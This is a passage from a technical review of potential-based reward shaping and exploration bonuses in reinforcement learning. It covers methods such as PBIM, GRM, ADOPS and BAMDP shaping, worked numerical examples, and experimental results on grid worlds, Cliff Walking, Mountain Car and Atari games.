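*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The starting state has a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, moving to the first goal gives a total reward of 900 and moving to the second gives 109, so the agent chooses the goal with no task reward.

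Grześ solves this by setting the potential of every goal to zero, so the two moves give the correct rewards of 0 and 100. In earlier work, he had instead set the shaping reward for entering a goal to zero. The potential of the state just before the goal is then never subtracted, so the agent keeps extra reward. The amount may differ between routes because they may pass through states with different potentials.

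A single goal can cause the same problem. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 but has a potential of −2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent receives 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8 for entering it, before subtracting the potential of the state it leaves. An agent that can wander forever would get a higher return by never reaching the goal.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same rule when a time limit cuts an episode short. The last state must then have a potential of zero even if it is an ordinary state that the agent has passed through many times.

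This rule also explains why a constant bonus is harmless in an endless task but not in one the agent can end. Müller and Kudenko note that a constant reward of c per step equals shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. If the task ends, the final potential has to be zero, so the last move should earn a reward of c/(1 − γ), as much as the agent would have collected by continuing forever. For c = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, that reward is 2, which the agent in the room with the noisy screen never received.

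### Potentials that change during learning

A potential based on novelty would have to change as the agent gains experience. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that this is safe as long as the agent uses each state's potential from the time it arrived there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time the agent arrived in s and t′ is the time it arrived in s′. The terms then cancel as before, and the total is minus the starting state's initial potential.

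The shaping reward for a round trip depends on when B's potential is measured. Suppose the potential is 5 when the agent arrives, which earns it 4.5, but drops to 2 during the visit because B is now less novel. If leaving subtracts the old potential of 5, the round trip is still worth zero. If leaving subtracts only the new potential of 2, which is 1.8 after discounting, the agent keeps 4.5 − 1.8 = 2.7, and the shaping again acts as an ordinary novelty bonus.

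Devlin and Kudenko proved that an agent can settle on a policy while the potential is still changing, which some researchers had thought impossible. They also demonstrated this with agents whose potentials were random numbers that never stabilised. Forbes and colleagues build on this work to convert curiosity rewards into potential-based ones.

Shaping needs more care when an agent learns from stored experience. Bahrpeyma warns against updating the potential of the state the agent entered but not that of the state it left, because the terms then no longer cancel. Updating both is safer because the stored rewards then have the same form as those from a fixed potential. But the rewards change with every update, so the agent has to keep revising its value estimates, and the theorem doesn't guarantee how well a neural network will do this.

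### Potentials for actions

A designer may want to recommend particular actions instead of states. Forbes and colleagues describe an extension by Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan in which each state-action pair has its own potential and the shaping reward is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action. The sum still collapses, but what remains depends on the first action:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a).

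This can change which action looks best. Suppose two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.9 for the task, and the designer gives the better one a potential of 0.5 and the other a potential of zero. Their shaped values are 0.5 and 0.9, so recommending the better action makes it look worse. The agent therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates whenever it chooses an action, so that it compares 1.0 with 0.9 again.

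### Shaping as a set of starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains how shaping can help an agent explore without changing the best policy by comparing two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards and starts with a table of estimates Q₀(s, a). The other receives only task rewards but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s).

Q-learning changes an estimate in proportion to its error. For the agent with shaping, the first error is

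r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max over a′ of Q₀(s′, a′) − Q₀(s, a),

and for the other agent it is

r + γ · max over a′ of [Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s)].

These are equal, so both agents change their estimates by the same amount, and by induction this stays true for any sequence of experiences they share. Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. If the agents choose actions only by comparing estimates within a state, they behave identically. This holds whether they always take the action with the highest estimate or take a random action a small fraction of the time.

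A fixed potential therefore acts as a first guess about how good each state is. The guess influences which actions the agent tries early, and experience gradually corrects it. Under the usual conditions for tabular Q-learning, the agent converges to the optimal policy whatever the guess was.

A good guess would have helped the agent that got stuck in the corridor with the tempting reward of 0.1 at the top exit. Suppose the potential of each square is its true optimal value, and both exits have a potential of zero. The rewards with shaping are then:

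| Square | Potential | Reward for moving up | Reward for moving down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (next to the top exit) | 0.81 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 3 (next to the goal) | 1.00 | −0.19 | 0 |

The first time the agent moves up from square 2, its estimate for that action falls below zero. The estimate for moving down is still zero, so the agent tries that next. It learns the best policy after at most one mistake in each square, even though it acts at random only to break ties.

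Designers rarely know the optimal values, but Ng and colleagues report that potentials based on rough guesses can substantially reduce learning time. In one test, the agent had to walk from one corner of a grid to the opposite one. Each step gave a reward of −1, and moves went in a random direction 20% of the time. Their potential was minus the number of steps to the goal divided by 0.8, since they expected about 0.8 steps of progress per move. Without discounting, the total reward is then −1 + 1.25 = 0.25 for a step towards the goal and −2.25 for a step away. They also tried a potential half as large. In another grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had collected.

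In small problems, Wiewiora recommends setting the starting estimates and leaving the reward alone. A designer can't easily set a neural network's initial outputs state by state, so shaping may still be useful there. Shaping is also useful if the potential changes during learning. Devlin and Kudenko prove that no set of starting values can reproduce a changing potential, because starting values can't reflect what the designer or agent learns later. A changing potential can keep influencing exploration throughout training without changing the goal.

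### An unchanged optimum can still be hard to find

Preserving the best policy doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it quickly, or at all. Suppose the designer of the corridor with the tempting exit gives square 3 a potential of −5 and every other square zero. Moving down from square 2 now gives a reward of −4.5, and the next move down, into the goal, gives 1 + 5 = 6. Their discounted total is −4.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 0.9, as before, so going down is still optimal. But an agent that starts with estimates of zero and always takes the action with the highest estimate may try the first move, receive −4.5 and never make that move again, because its estimate for moving up never falls below zero.

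Wiewiora makes a related point about goal-reaching tasks. If the agent's value estimates start below the optimal values, the number of steps it needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If they start above the optimal values and the environment is deterministic, the number grows only polynomially. A potential acts as a set of starting values, so a poorly chosen one can cause the same exponential delay.

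Even a perfect potential can fail if it doesn't suit the agent's starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko tested this in a 25 × 25 grid with a reward only at the goal, using the true optimal values as the potential. When the estimates all started at −1 or all started at 1, the agent did not converge within 100,000 training steps. By Wiewiora's equivalence, these agents are the same as unshaped agents whose starting values are all 1 too low or all 1 too high.

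With these potentials, the best action always has a shaped value of zero and every other action has a negative one. If the estimates start at 1, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try all of them, often several times, before it can tell which is best. If they start at −1, almost any action turns out better than estimated, so the agent tends to repeat whichever one it tried first. Starting at zero led to fast convergence in the experiment, although performance took much longer to stabilise. Müller and Kudenko argue that the best starting value lies between zero and the shaped value of the second-best action, because the agent can then identify the best action as soon as it tries it.

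They suggest adding a constant to the potential when the estimates themselves are hard to change. For example, if the estimates start at 1 and ordinary moves give no task reward, the designer subtracts 1 from the potential of every state except those that end the episode. This doesn't change which policy is optimal, but it makes up for the high starting estimates. But every move that ends the episode now gives a reward 1 higher than before, whether it leads to the goal or to a worthless exit, so early in training the agent may concentrate on ending the episode in any way it can.

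Discounting can also make the shaping reward negative for a small step in the right direction, so the step can look like a mistake to an agent that has not yet learned what follows it. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent moves from a state with a potential of 5 to a better state with a potential of 5.5. The shaping reward is 0.9 × 5.5 − 5 = −0.05. For the reward to be positive, the new potential would have to be above 5.56, or above 5.05 if γ were 0.99.

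## Can an exploration bonus be converted into a form that preserves the optimum?

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but most designers start with a bonus rather than a potential. The original theorem also requires the extra reward to depend only on the states before and after a move, whereas most exploration bonuses also depend on the agent's earlier experience. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that turn any bonus into a form that cannot change the best policy.

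### A conversion that failed

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed the first such recipe. While their agent learns the task, it also learns a potential Φ(s, a) for each action in each state. It learns this potential as a second value function, whose reward is minus the designer's extra reward b. Once the potential has converged, it satisfies, on average,

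Φ(s, a) = −b + γΦ(s′, a′),

where a′ is the agent's next action. Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = b, so the agent receives shaping rewards that match the designer's extra reward on average. If all the potentials start at zero, the shaping rewards over the agent's whole life add up to −Φ(s₀, a₀) = 0. This seemed to guarantee that the best policy would stay the same.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian et al., 2020), which Harutyunyan co-wrote, refuted this claim. Forbes and colleagues explain that the conversion protects only the first action in a trajectory. Each step's shaping reward includes the potential of the next action, so an action affects the shaping reward of the previous step as well as its own. These two effects cancel when measured from the start of the agent's life. But when the agent chooses the action, the previous step is already in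 the past, so only the term −Φ(s, a) still counts.

Suppose two actions end the episode with task rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and the designer adds a reward of 0.5 for the worse one. The learned potentials are 0 and −0.5, so the shaped values are 1.0 and 1.4, and the agent takes the worse action, just as it would with a plain bonus of 0.5. If the agent added each potential back before comparing actions, as with Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan's action potentials, it would choose correctly given accurate estimates, but the extra reward would no longer influence its choice.

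Even without this flaw, the method would not suit novelty bonuses. Forbes and colleagues point out that its proof requires the second value function to converge, which may never happen if the bonus keeps changing. Behboudian and colleagues instead proposed Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), which fades the extra reward to zero.

### Pay the bonus now and subtract it later

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a simpler conversion. Their method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), pays the agent its usual bonus at every step except the last one of the episode. At the last step, it subtracts all the earlier bonuses, enlarged to make up for discounting. If an episode has N steps, numbered from 0 to N − 1, and F_n is the bonus at step n, the final correction is

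−( F₀/γ^(N−1) + F₁/γ^(N−2) + … + F_(N−2)/γ ).

In the corridor with γ = 0.9, suppose an agent in square 3 steps up for a bonus of 0.2, comes back and then enters the goal. On the third step it receives the task reward of 1, less 0.2/0.81, which leaves 0.753. Its discounted total is 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.753 = 0.81, which is the task value of reaching the goal two steps late. Going straight down is worth 1, so the detour is no longer the better choice.

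PBIM is a form of potential-based shaping. Let U_t be the discounted sum of the bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. The bonus at step t is then F_t = U_t − γU_(t+1), so every bonus is already a difference of potentials, with Φ_t = −U_t. U_t depends on the future, but the agent doesn't need to know it because it receives only the difference. Over an episode, ordinary bonuses add up to a discounted total of U₀, which depends on what the agent did. PBIM changes the last potential so that this total becomes zero.

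No action gains from the bonus, because the later subtraction cancels any bonus the agent receives from step t onward. The bonuses it received before step t are also subtracted, but no later action can change that subtraction. All actions at step t therefore lose the same amount, so their ranking depends only on task reward. This also holds when the bonus depends on counts or network weights from earlier episodes.

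The argument requires that episodes end and that an action cannot change bonuses the agent has already received. Forbes and colleagues call the second condition "future-agnostic". Count bonuses, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and RND meet this condition. Empowerment, which rewards states where the agent's actions strongly influence what happens next, generally doesn't.

The converted bonus can still guide exploration because the agent takes time to learn that the bonus will later be subtracted. Forbes and colleagues deliberately delay the subtraction so that the agent follows the bonus for a while before learning that doing so gains it nothing. But most exploration bonuses are positive, so with the delay the agent receives small positive rewards throughout the episode and a large negative one at the end. It may temporarily learn to avoid the states where episodes end, which often include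 the goal. A normalised version reduces this problem by subtracting the average bonus from each bonus, so that both the adjusted bonuses and the final correction average zero.

### Choosing when to subtract

Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), also by Forbes and colleagues, lets the designer choose when the subtraction happens. A matching function m(t, i) gives the fraction of the bonus from step i that the agent loses at step t. The converted bonus is

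F′_t = F_t − Σ over i ≤ t of m(t, i) · F_i/γ^(t−i).

The fractions subtracted for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and none may be subtracted before the agent receives that bonus. Forbes and colleagues prove that every conversion of this kind preserves the optimal policies, given the future-agnostic condition. They also prove that any potential-based reward that satisfies their condition for preserving the optimum can be written in this form.

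In their experiments, the agent loses each bonus D steps after receiving it, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. With D = 0 the bonus disappears immediately, and with a D as long as the episode the method is PBIM. With D = 1 the agent receives

F_t − F_(t−1)/γ

at most steps, which is potential-based shaping with the latest bonus, divided by γ, as the potential. The agent gains by moving to a more novel place and loses by moving to a less novel one. Suppose γ = 0.99 and every step in an unfamiliar room has a bonus of 0.1. Entering from a fully familiar room earns 0.1, each further step inside costs 0.001, and leaving costs 0.101. The agent therefore has a reason to enter the room but a slight reason not to stay there.

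### DoorKey and Cliff Walking

Forbes and colleagues tested both methods in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The task reward is 1 at the goal, and discounting makes the return higher the sooner the agent gets there. The bonus was α/n, where n is the number of times the agent had been on its current square in that episode, counted separately with and without the key.

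If α is large enough, an agent can increase its total return by waiting. At γ = 0.995, waiting for one step reduces task value by at most 0.005. With α = 0.025, the first wait on a new square adds a bonus of 0.0125, the second 0.0083 and the third 0.00625, so all three increase the total return if one ignores the later bonuses they delay. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.005, a wait reduces task value by up to 0.01 and adds a bonus of at most 0.0025, so waiting close to the goal never increases the total return.

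The table shows the average episode length at the end of training, where shorter is better, and how long the agent took to converge in the setting where it gains reward by delaying. An episode could last at most 640 steps.

| Bonus | Steps per episode, α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | Steps per episode, α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | Training steps to converge, second setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 634.8 | did not converge |
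| Plain bonus | 37.3 | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| PBIM | 37.1 | 634.7 | did not converge |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| GRM, D = 10 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 1.18 million |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 36.8 | 38.0 | 1.19 million |
| GRM, D = 1 | 36.2 | 35.7 | 5.86 million |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 36.9 | 37.5 | 1.67 million |

In the second setting, the agent without a bonus almost never reached the goal, and the agent with the plain bonus reached it but took about 26 more steps than necessary. GRM removed nearly all of these extra steps. Normalised PBIM removed less than half of them, and the agent with unnormalised PBIM did not learn the task at all, even though both versions leave the optimal policies unchanged. Forbes and colleagues suggest that PBIM makes the subtraction so hard for the agent to detect that it is slow to stop seeking the bonus.

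The results depend heavily on the settings. With α = 0.02 instead of 0.025, GRM with D = 1 and no normalisation also failed to learn. The averages are taken over the last part of training, and the reported spread is across 16 parallel copies of the environment. Without repeated training runs, it's hard to tell how much of this variation is due to chance.

The Cliff Walking experiment tested whether a conversion stops an unnecessary bonus from doing harm. A tabular Q-learning agent had to walk along the edge of a cliff to a goal, and the shortest safe route took 13 steps for a total reward of 88. The bonus came from RND with a very low learning rate, which kept it from fading to zero, since a bonus that faded would have preserved the optimal policy without any conversion. The agent without a bonus found the best route after about 500 of the 5,000 episodes. With the plain bonus, the agent took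 about 4,000 episodes to reach similar rewards and settled on a worse route.

Ten agents trained with each method. In tests without random actions, only the agents trained with no bonus or with either version of GRM at D = 1 consistently took the best route. The normalised versions of PBIM and GRM with D = 10 learned about as quickly, but some of their agents ended up taking longer routes.

A longer cliff, on a grid 50 squares wide, was meant to make the bonus necessary, but the agent without a bonus again did as well as the best of the others, averaging a total reward of about 48 out of a possible 49. The Cliff Walking results are therefore evidence that some conversions prevent harm, but not that they help an agent explore.

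### Why long episodes break the conversion

PBIM's final correction subtracts the first bonus divided by γ^(N−1). With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, this multiplies the bonus by about 23,000, so an agent that received 0.01 at the start loses about 230 at the end. Discounted to the first step, the two amounts are equal. But the learning algorithm must also estimate values near the end of the episode, where the loss is hardly discounted.

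| Steps in the episode | Multiplier at γ = 0.99 | Multiplier at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 2.7 |
| 4,500 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 90 |

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in Montezuma's Revenge, with episodes of up to 4,500 steps and a discount factor of 0.99 for the bonus. Final rewards had magnitudes of around 10¹⁹. The agent almost immediately settled on a single action, standing still, and never scored.

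A short delay avoids these huge numbers, since a delay of ten steps multiplies the bonus by only 1.1. In single runs with a range of delays, shorter ones did consistently better, and D = 1 did best. But with a short delay, the agent may soon learn that the bonus is worthless, possibly before it has found any task reward. A designer using GRM can lengthen the delay to postpone this, but the correction can then become too large to learn from.

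### Changing the bonus only where it reverses a choice

Potential-based methods make the total bonus the same for every action, which is stricter than necessary to preserve the optimum. For example, a bonus equal to the task reward would double every value and leave the best policy unchanged. GRM would still stop the agent's actions from affecting the total bonus, which would remove much of the information the bonus contained.

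Forbes and colleagues designed Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS) to keep such harmless bonuses. The agent estimates two values for its current policy, one for future task reward and one for future bonuses. For each action, it compares the sum of task value and bonus value with the same sum for the policy as a whole:

- If the action's task value is lower than the policy's, ADOPS caps the action's sum just below the policy's sum.
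- If the action's task value is at least as high as the policy's, ADOPS raises the action's sum to the policy's sum if it was lower.

Suppose the current policy is worth 1.0 in task reward and 0.1 in bonuses, for a sum of 1.1:

| Action's task value | Action's bonus value | Sum before | Sum after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 1.20 | just below 1.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
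| 1.0 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

ADOPS changes the bonus only in the second and third rows, where the original bonus would have made the optimal actions differ from those under the task reward alone. The method doesn't require episodes to end, and the bonus may depend on future actions.

The proof relies on an assumption about the learning algorithm. ADOPS compares each action with the current policy, not with the best action, so learning could in principle stop at a policy that always takes a mediocre action. Suppose the policy always takes an action worth 0.9 when another is worth 1.0. ADOPS ensures that the better action's sum is at least as high as the policy's, but the two may be tied. If the policy takes the better action even occasionally, its task value rises above 0.9, and ADOPS then makes the mediocre action's sum strictly lower than the policy's. Forbes and colleagues call the original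 policy "unstable" because any mixture of the two actions favours the better one. They assume that the algorithm never converges to an unstable policy, which they consider reasonable for any competent algorithm that explores small changes to its policy.

In practice the push may be very weak. ADOPS lowers a capped action to ε below the policy's sum, with ε set to 10⁻⁷. An agent with noisy estimates may be unable to detect such a small difference.

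The proof also uses the policy's true values, whereas the agent has only estimates from its critics, the networks that predict future rewards. Forbes and colleagues extend the result to estimates with bounded errors, provided the underlying algorithm converges. But if a critic underestimates an action's task value, ADOPS may remove a bonus that would have led the agent to discover the mistake. This is most likely early in training because, before the agent has found any task reward, its estimates may differ between actions only because of noise, which makes ADOPS's correction largely arbitrary.

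The researchers therefore also tested a variant, ADOPES, which leaves the bonus unchanged at first, then gradually increases the weight of the correction from 0 to 1. The agent explores with an ordinary bonus while its critics are still inaccurate, and the full correction applies only at the end of training.

### The Montezuma's Revenge runs

All the agents used the same learning algorithm and an RND bonus. The researchers did not clip task rewards to the range from −1 to 1, as earlier work had done, because clipping can itself change which policy is optimal. The table compares each method's average task reward with that of plain RND, which also had 20 runs. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

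| Method | Runs | Compared with plain RND |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM, each version | 1 | never scored |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 10 | lower, p = 0.009 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 10 | lower, p = 0.031 |
| PIES | 20 | lower, p = 0.059 |
| ADOPS | 20 | higher on average |
| ADOPES | 20 | higher, p = 0.038 |
| ADOPES, half the bonus weight | 20 | higher on average |

None of the earlier methods beat plain RND. PIES did well at first, but its score fell quickly as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and it never recovered. All three versions of ADOPS beat PIES (p < 0.0001 for each), but Forbes and colleagues report a significant improvement over RND only for ADOPES.

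That improvement is modest evidence, because three versions had a chance to beat RND and a standard correction for three comparisons would raise the p-value from 0.038 to 0.11. The bonus weight may also explain part of the difference. The experiments used a weight of 1, the default from the original RND work, but the paper suggests, based on the early success of PIES, that a lower weight would probably have been better. ADOPES with half the weight also learned faster than the other versions. The experiments didn't include plain RND at a lower weight, so they don't show whether ADOPES would beat a well-tuned bonus.

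Montezuma's Revenge depends unusually heavily on exploration, and Ali Taïga and colleagues found that bonuses that help there often lower scores in other games. The game is a demanding test of whether a converted bonus is still useful, and PBIM, GRM and PIES did poorly on it. It is less informative about optimality, since a higher score doesn't show that the agent's final policy is optimal. Researchers can compare a policy with a known optimum in DoorKey or Cliff Walking, but ADOPS has no reported results in either.

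### Potentials over what the agent knows

In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell start from a different view of what a bonus is for. PBIM takes back every bonus at the end of the episode, but the information the agent gained is still useful in the next one. They therefore define a potential φ(h) over the agent's entire history h, which includes everything it has observed since training began. The shaping reward is

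γφ(h_t) − φ(h_(t−1)),

where h_t is the history up to step t. The potential can measure how much the agent has learned as well as where it is. For example, it could be the number of different states the agent has ever visited.

The name comes from the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), which treats learning as a decision problem. Its states include the agent's history, and a policy for it is a complete learning algorithm. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a history-dependent extra reward preserves the Bayes-optimal learning algorithm in every BAMDP if and only if it has the form above. The proof that this form is sufficient uses the same cancelling sum as the original theorem.

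One experiment tested this result on a meta-learning agent that played two slot machines for ten pulls. The machines had payout probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, in random order. The potential was the number of times the agent had pulled whichever machine paid out first. Using this potential helped the agent find a good strategy sooner, but giving it the same number directly as a bonus made it stick with the first machine to pay out, even when that was the worse one.

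But the Bayes-optimal algorithm may leave an action untested when investigating it isn't worthwhile, so preserving that algorithm doesn't guarantee a task-optimal policy. Bahrpeyma warns more generally that an optimality result for a process augmented with the agent's knowledge doesn't apply to the original problem.

A separate theorem covers ordinary reinforcement learning. If the potential is bounded and never decreases during training, then for any ε > 0 there is a point in training after which every policy that maximises the shaped return is within ε of optimal for the task.

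The proof again adds up the shaping rewards in an episode. If the episode starts at step t and has N steps, they total

γ^N φ(h_(t+N)) − φ(h_t).

The starting potential is the same for every policy, but a policy that discovers something can raise the final potential. Unlike PBIM, this method therefore lets a discovery increase the episode's return, so the best policy for the shaped reward may temporarily differ from the task-optimal one. But a bounded potential that never decreases can rise by more than ε only finitely many times. After the last such rise, a policy that follows the shaped reward can't gain more than ε from further discoveries.

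The theorem doesn't say when this happens, or whether a learning algorithm will find such a policy.

For example, suppose an agent can pull any of 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10, and the potential is the number of different levers it has tried. With γ = 0.9, an agent that has tried k levers receives a shaping reward of 0.9(k + 1) − k for trying a new one and 0.9k − k for repeating an old one, so a new lever always earns 0.9 more. After the agent has tried all the levers, each earns the same shaping reward, and only the task reward distinguishes them. In the researchers' experiment, this potential made a neural-network agent try more levers and still settle on the correct one. A bonus for varied behaviour made it keep switching between the correct lever and others.

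The theorem assumes that all episodes have the same length. If the potential stays at 10 and γ = 0.99, every further step gives a shaping reward of 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, so an agent could gain by ending the episode early. Lidayan and colleagues solve this by adding the shaping rewards for all the missing steps to the reward for the last step.

### The Mountain Car test

Mountain Car is a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The agent receives −1 per step, and an episode ends when the car reaches the goal or after 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding the car's distance from the bottom of the valley, using ten runs for each.

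With the distance given directly as a bonus, the car at first got further up the slopes, but the agent then learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as an ordinary state potential preserved the optimal policy but didn't help the agent learn. The suggested reason is that the car loses potential whenever it rolls back, which it has to do to gain speed.

In the third version, the potential was the greatest distance the car had reached at any time during training, smoothed so that it rose gradually. Because this potential never falls, the agent received no extra penalty for rolling back. It explored further, learned to reach the goal sooner than without shaping, and did not start avoiding the goal.

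This potential uses knowledge of the task, because the designers knew that the car has to get further from the bottom of the valley. For a more general bonus, they converted the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, whose prediction error can rise and fall and so can't serve directly as a potential in their theorem. They replaced this error with two potentials. One depends only on the current state and measures how badly a fixed model predicts its features. The other is the best accuracy that the agent's own model has reached so far on a fixed set of test transitions. Watching a noisy TV can't improve this accuracy indefinitely, so the agent has no lasting reason to keep watching.

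They tried this in a chain of eight states with a noisy TV near the start and the task reward at the far end. When the plain curiosity bonus was large enough, a Q-learning agent reliably ended up watching the TV and earned almost no task reward. On average over 20 runs, an agent with the converted bonus found the task reward sooner than an agent without any bonus and kept collecting it. The conversion takes more work than PBIM or GRM because the designer has to choose the fixed model and the test transitions. In a larger problem, the designer would also have to update both occasionally as the agent reaches new places, and keep each set of test transitions in use long enough for the accuracy to level off.

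## How do bonuses affect task scores, and does reducing them help?

Most designers who use an exploration bonus add it to the reward without converting it, then judge the agent by its score on the task. The score is easy to measure, but it depends both on how well the agent has learned and on which policy maximises its objective.

### Sixty Atari games with one agent

Early results on bonuses were hard to compare because researchers used different learning algorithms and amounts of training. Ali Taïga and colleagues therefore tested four bonuses in the same agent, Rainbow, a 2018 Q-learning agent that uses neural networks. Two of the bonuses were pseudo-counts from different density models, and the others were ICM and RND. They also ran Rainbow without a bonus, using either ε-greedy exploration, which takes random actions a small fraction of the time, or NoisyNets, which adds noise to the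 network's weights. They averaged five runs, usually of 200 million frames each. As was standard then, they tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and kept those settings for the other games.

On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both pseudo-counts averaged close to 5,000 points, while ε-greedy did poorly and ICM did only a little better. But on the six other games that researchers considered hard to explore, no bonus visibly beat ε-greedy, and on Gravitar ε-greedy did significantly better than all of them. These games were considered hard because an older agent couldn't score well on them with ε-greedy, but stronger agents can.

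Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised some scores and lowered others by about as much, and the gains weren't concentrated in the hard games. Only NoisyNets brought a general improvement. Ali Taïga and colleagues then retuned RND and one of the pseudo-counts on five other games, which raised scores on those five but not on other easy games.

Longer training generally didn't make the bonuses more effective either. With a billion frames, scores on the hard games levelled off or fell, and on Montezuma's Revenge only RND benefited. The researchers suggest that the bonus may collapse once an agent stops making progress, leaving little incentive to explore. They also suspect that Rainbow makes bonuses partly redundant. It stores past experience and replays the most informative parts more often, so it can learn from a rare reward without needing a bonus to send it back to the same place.

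### Comparisons from 2026

More recent comparisons cover fewer tasks, and their results are also mixed. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests several exploration methods on six Atari games. ACB, which computes its bonus from an ensemble of 128 predictors, learned early in Pong but then failed to converge to an optimal policy. No method did well in Private Eye. According to the paper, the exact reasons for an agent's performance in such games are hard to determine.

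Smaller tasks make it easier to see why a bonus helps. In one from *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, the agent must look at a cue near the start, remember it, and choose the matching branch at a distant junction. The agent sees only a 3 × 3 area, so it has to go and look for the cue. The E3B bonus raised the success rate of three of the five memory networks from 49–50%, no better than guessing, to 91–98%. A fourth network fell from 86% without a bonus to 76% with E3B, although the difference over ten runs could be due to chance.

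In this task, the bonus gave the agent a reason to look for information it would otherwise have missed. The dictation task has no such information to find, which is consistent with the bonuses' negligible effect there.

### Why a lower score doesn't prove that the optimum moved

Ali Taïga and colleagues' raw scores vary greatly depending on when in training they are measured. The table compares ε-greedy with the older of the two pseudo-count bonuses after 10 million and 50 million frames.

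| Game | ε-greedy, 10 million | Bonus, 10 million | ε-greedy, 50 million | Bonus, 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 5,233 | 1,747 | 12,427 | 12,334 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 9.8 | 19.5 | 19.9 |
| Tennis | −2.8 | −21.2 | −0.1 | 22.1 |
| Robotank | 22.5 | 1.8 | 62.2 | 4.6 |

In Kangaroo, the agent with the bonus at first scored a third as much as the other agent, but it had nearly caught up by 50 million frames. The bonus slowed learning, but the later scores don't suggest that it changed the optimal policy. In Tennis, the order reversed. In Robotank, the agent with the bonus was still far behind, which could mean that the bonus changed the optimal policy or that the agent needed more training.

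The main comparison across 60 games uses the area under the learning curve, which gives early scores as much weight as late ones. A bonus that only delays learning therefore counts as harmful, even if agents trained with and without it end up with the same policy. On the easier games, scores kept rising when the researchers extended training to a billion frames, so the agents had probably not converged after 200 million.

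Unfinished learning is one possible cause. Another is that a changing bonus gives the value estimates a moving target. According to Bahrpeyma, the relationship between how fast a reward adapts and how stable learning remains is unresolved.

Poor tuning can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues tried several bonus weights on a selection of Atari games. A weight that made the bonus about as large as the task reward helped RND substantially in James Bond but hurt it in Yars' Revenge. Oh, Yoon and Kim (2026) study teams of agents in *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and warn that small changes to β can cause training to fail catastrophically.

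An agent can also get stuck at a poor policy that looks fully converged. In the penalty version of MysteryPath, the agents without a bonus that never succeeded typically never stepped off the path during the last 80% of training, and the error in their value estimates was close to zero. A designer could not have told from those measurements that a better policy existed.

### Removing the bonus and continuing to train

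One way to separate these causes is to train two copies of the final agent for the same number of additional steps, one with the bonus and one on task reward alone. If both improve equally, the agent had not finished learning. If only the copy without the bonus improves, the bonus was holding the score down, either because it favoured other behaviour or because changes in the bonus disrupted learning.

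A third copy can distinguish between these two explanations. It keeps receiving the bonus, but the networks that compute the bonus stop training, so the same observation always earns the same amount. If this copy recovers, the changing bonus probably caused the low score. If it stays at the low score while the copy without a bonus recovers, a changed optimum becomes more likely.

If no copy improves, the result is ambiguous, because an agent at a local optimum may stay there after the bonus is gone. The designer can then compare the agent's policy with one that has a better task score, perhaps from an agent trained without a bonus, by measuring each policy's discounted task reward plus frozen bonus. Suppose the low-scoring agent watches the noisy screen from the earlier example, at γ = 0.99. If watching earns 0.02 per step, its total is 2, against 0.914 for walking to the goal, so the bonus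 does favour watching. If watching earns 0.005 per step, its total is 0.5, so the agent has failed to maximise its own objective and its low score is not evidence that the optimum moved.

A single badly chosen learning rate could hold back all the copies, so the designer would also have to repeat the comparison with several settings and random seeds.

### Fading the bonus to zero

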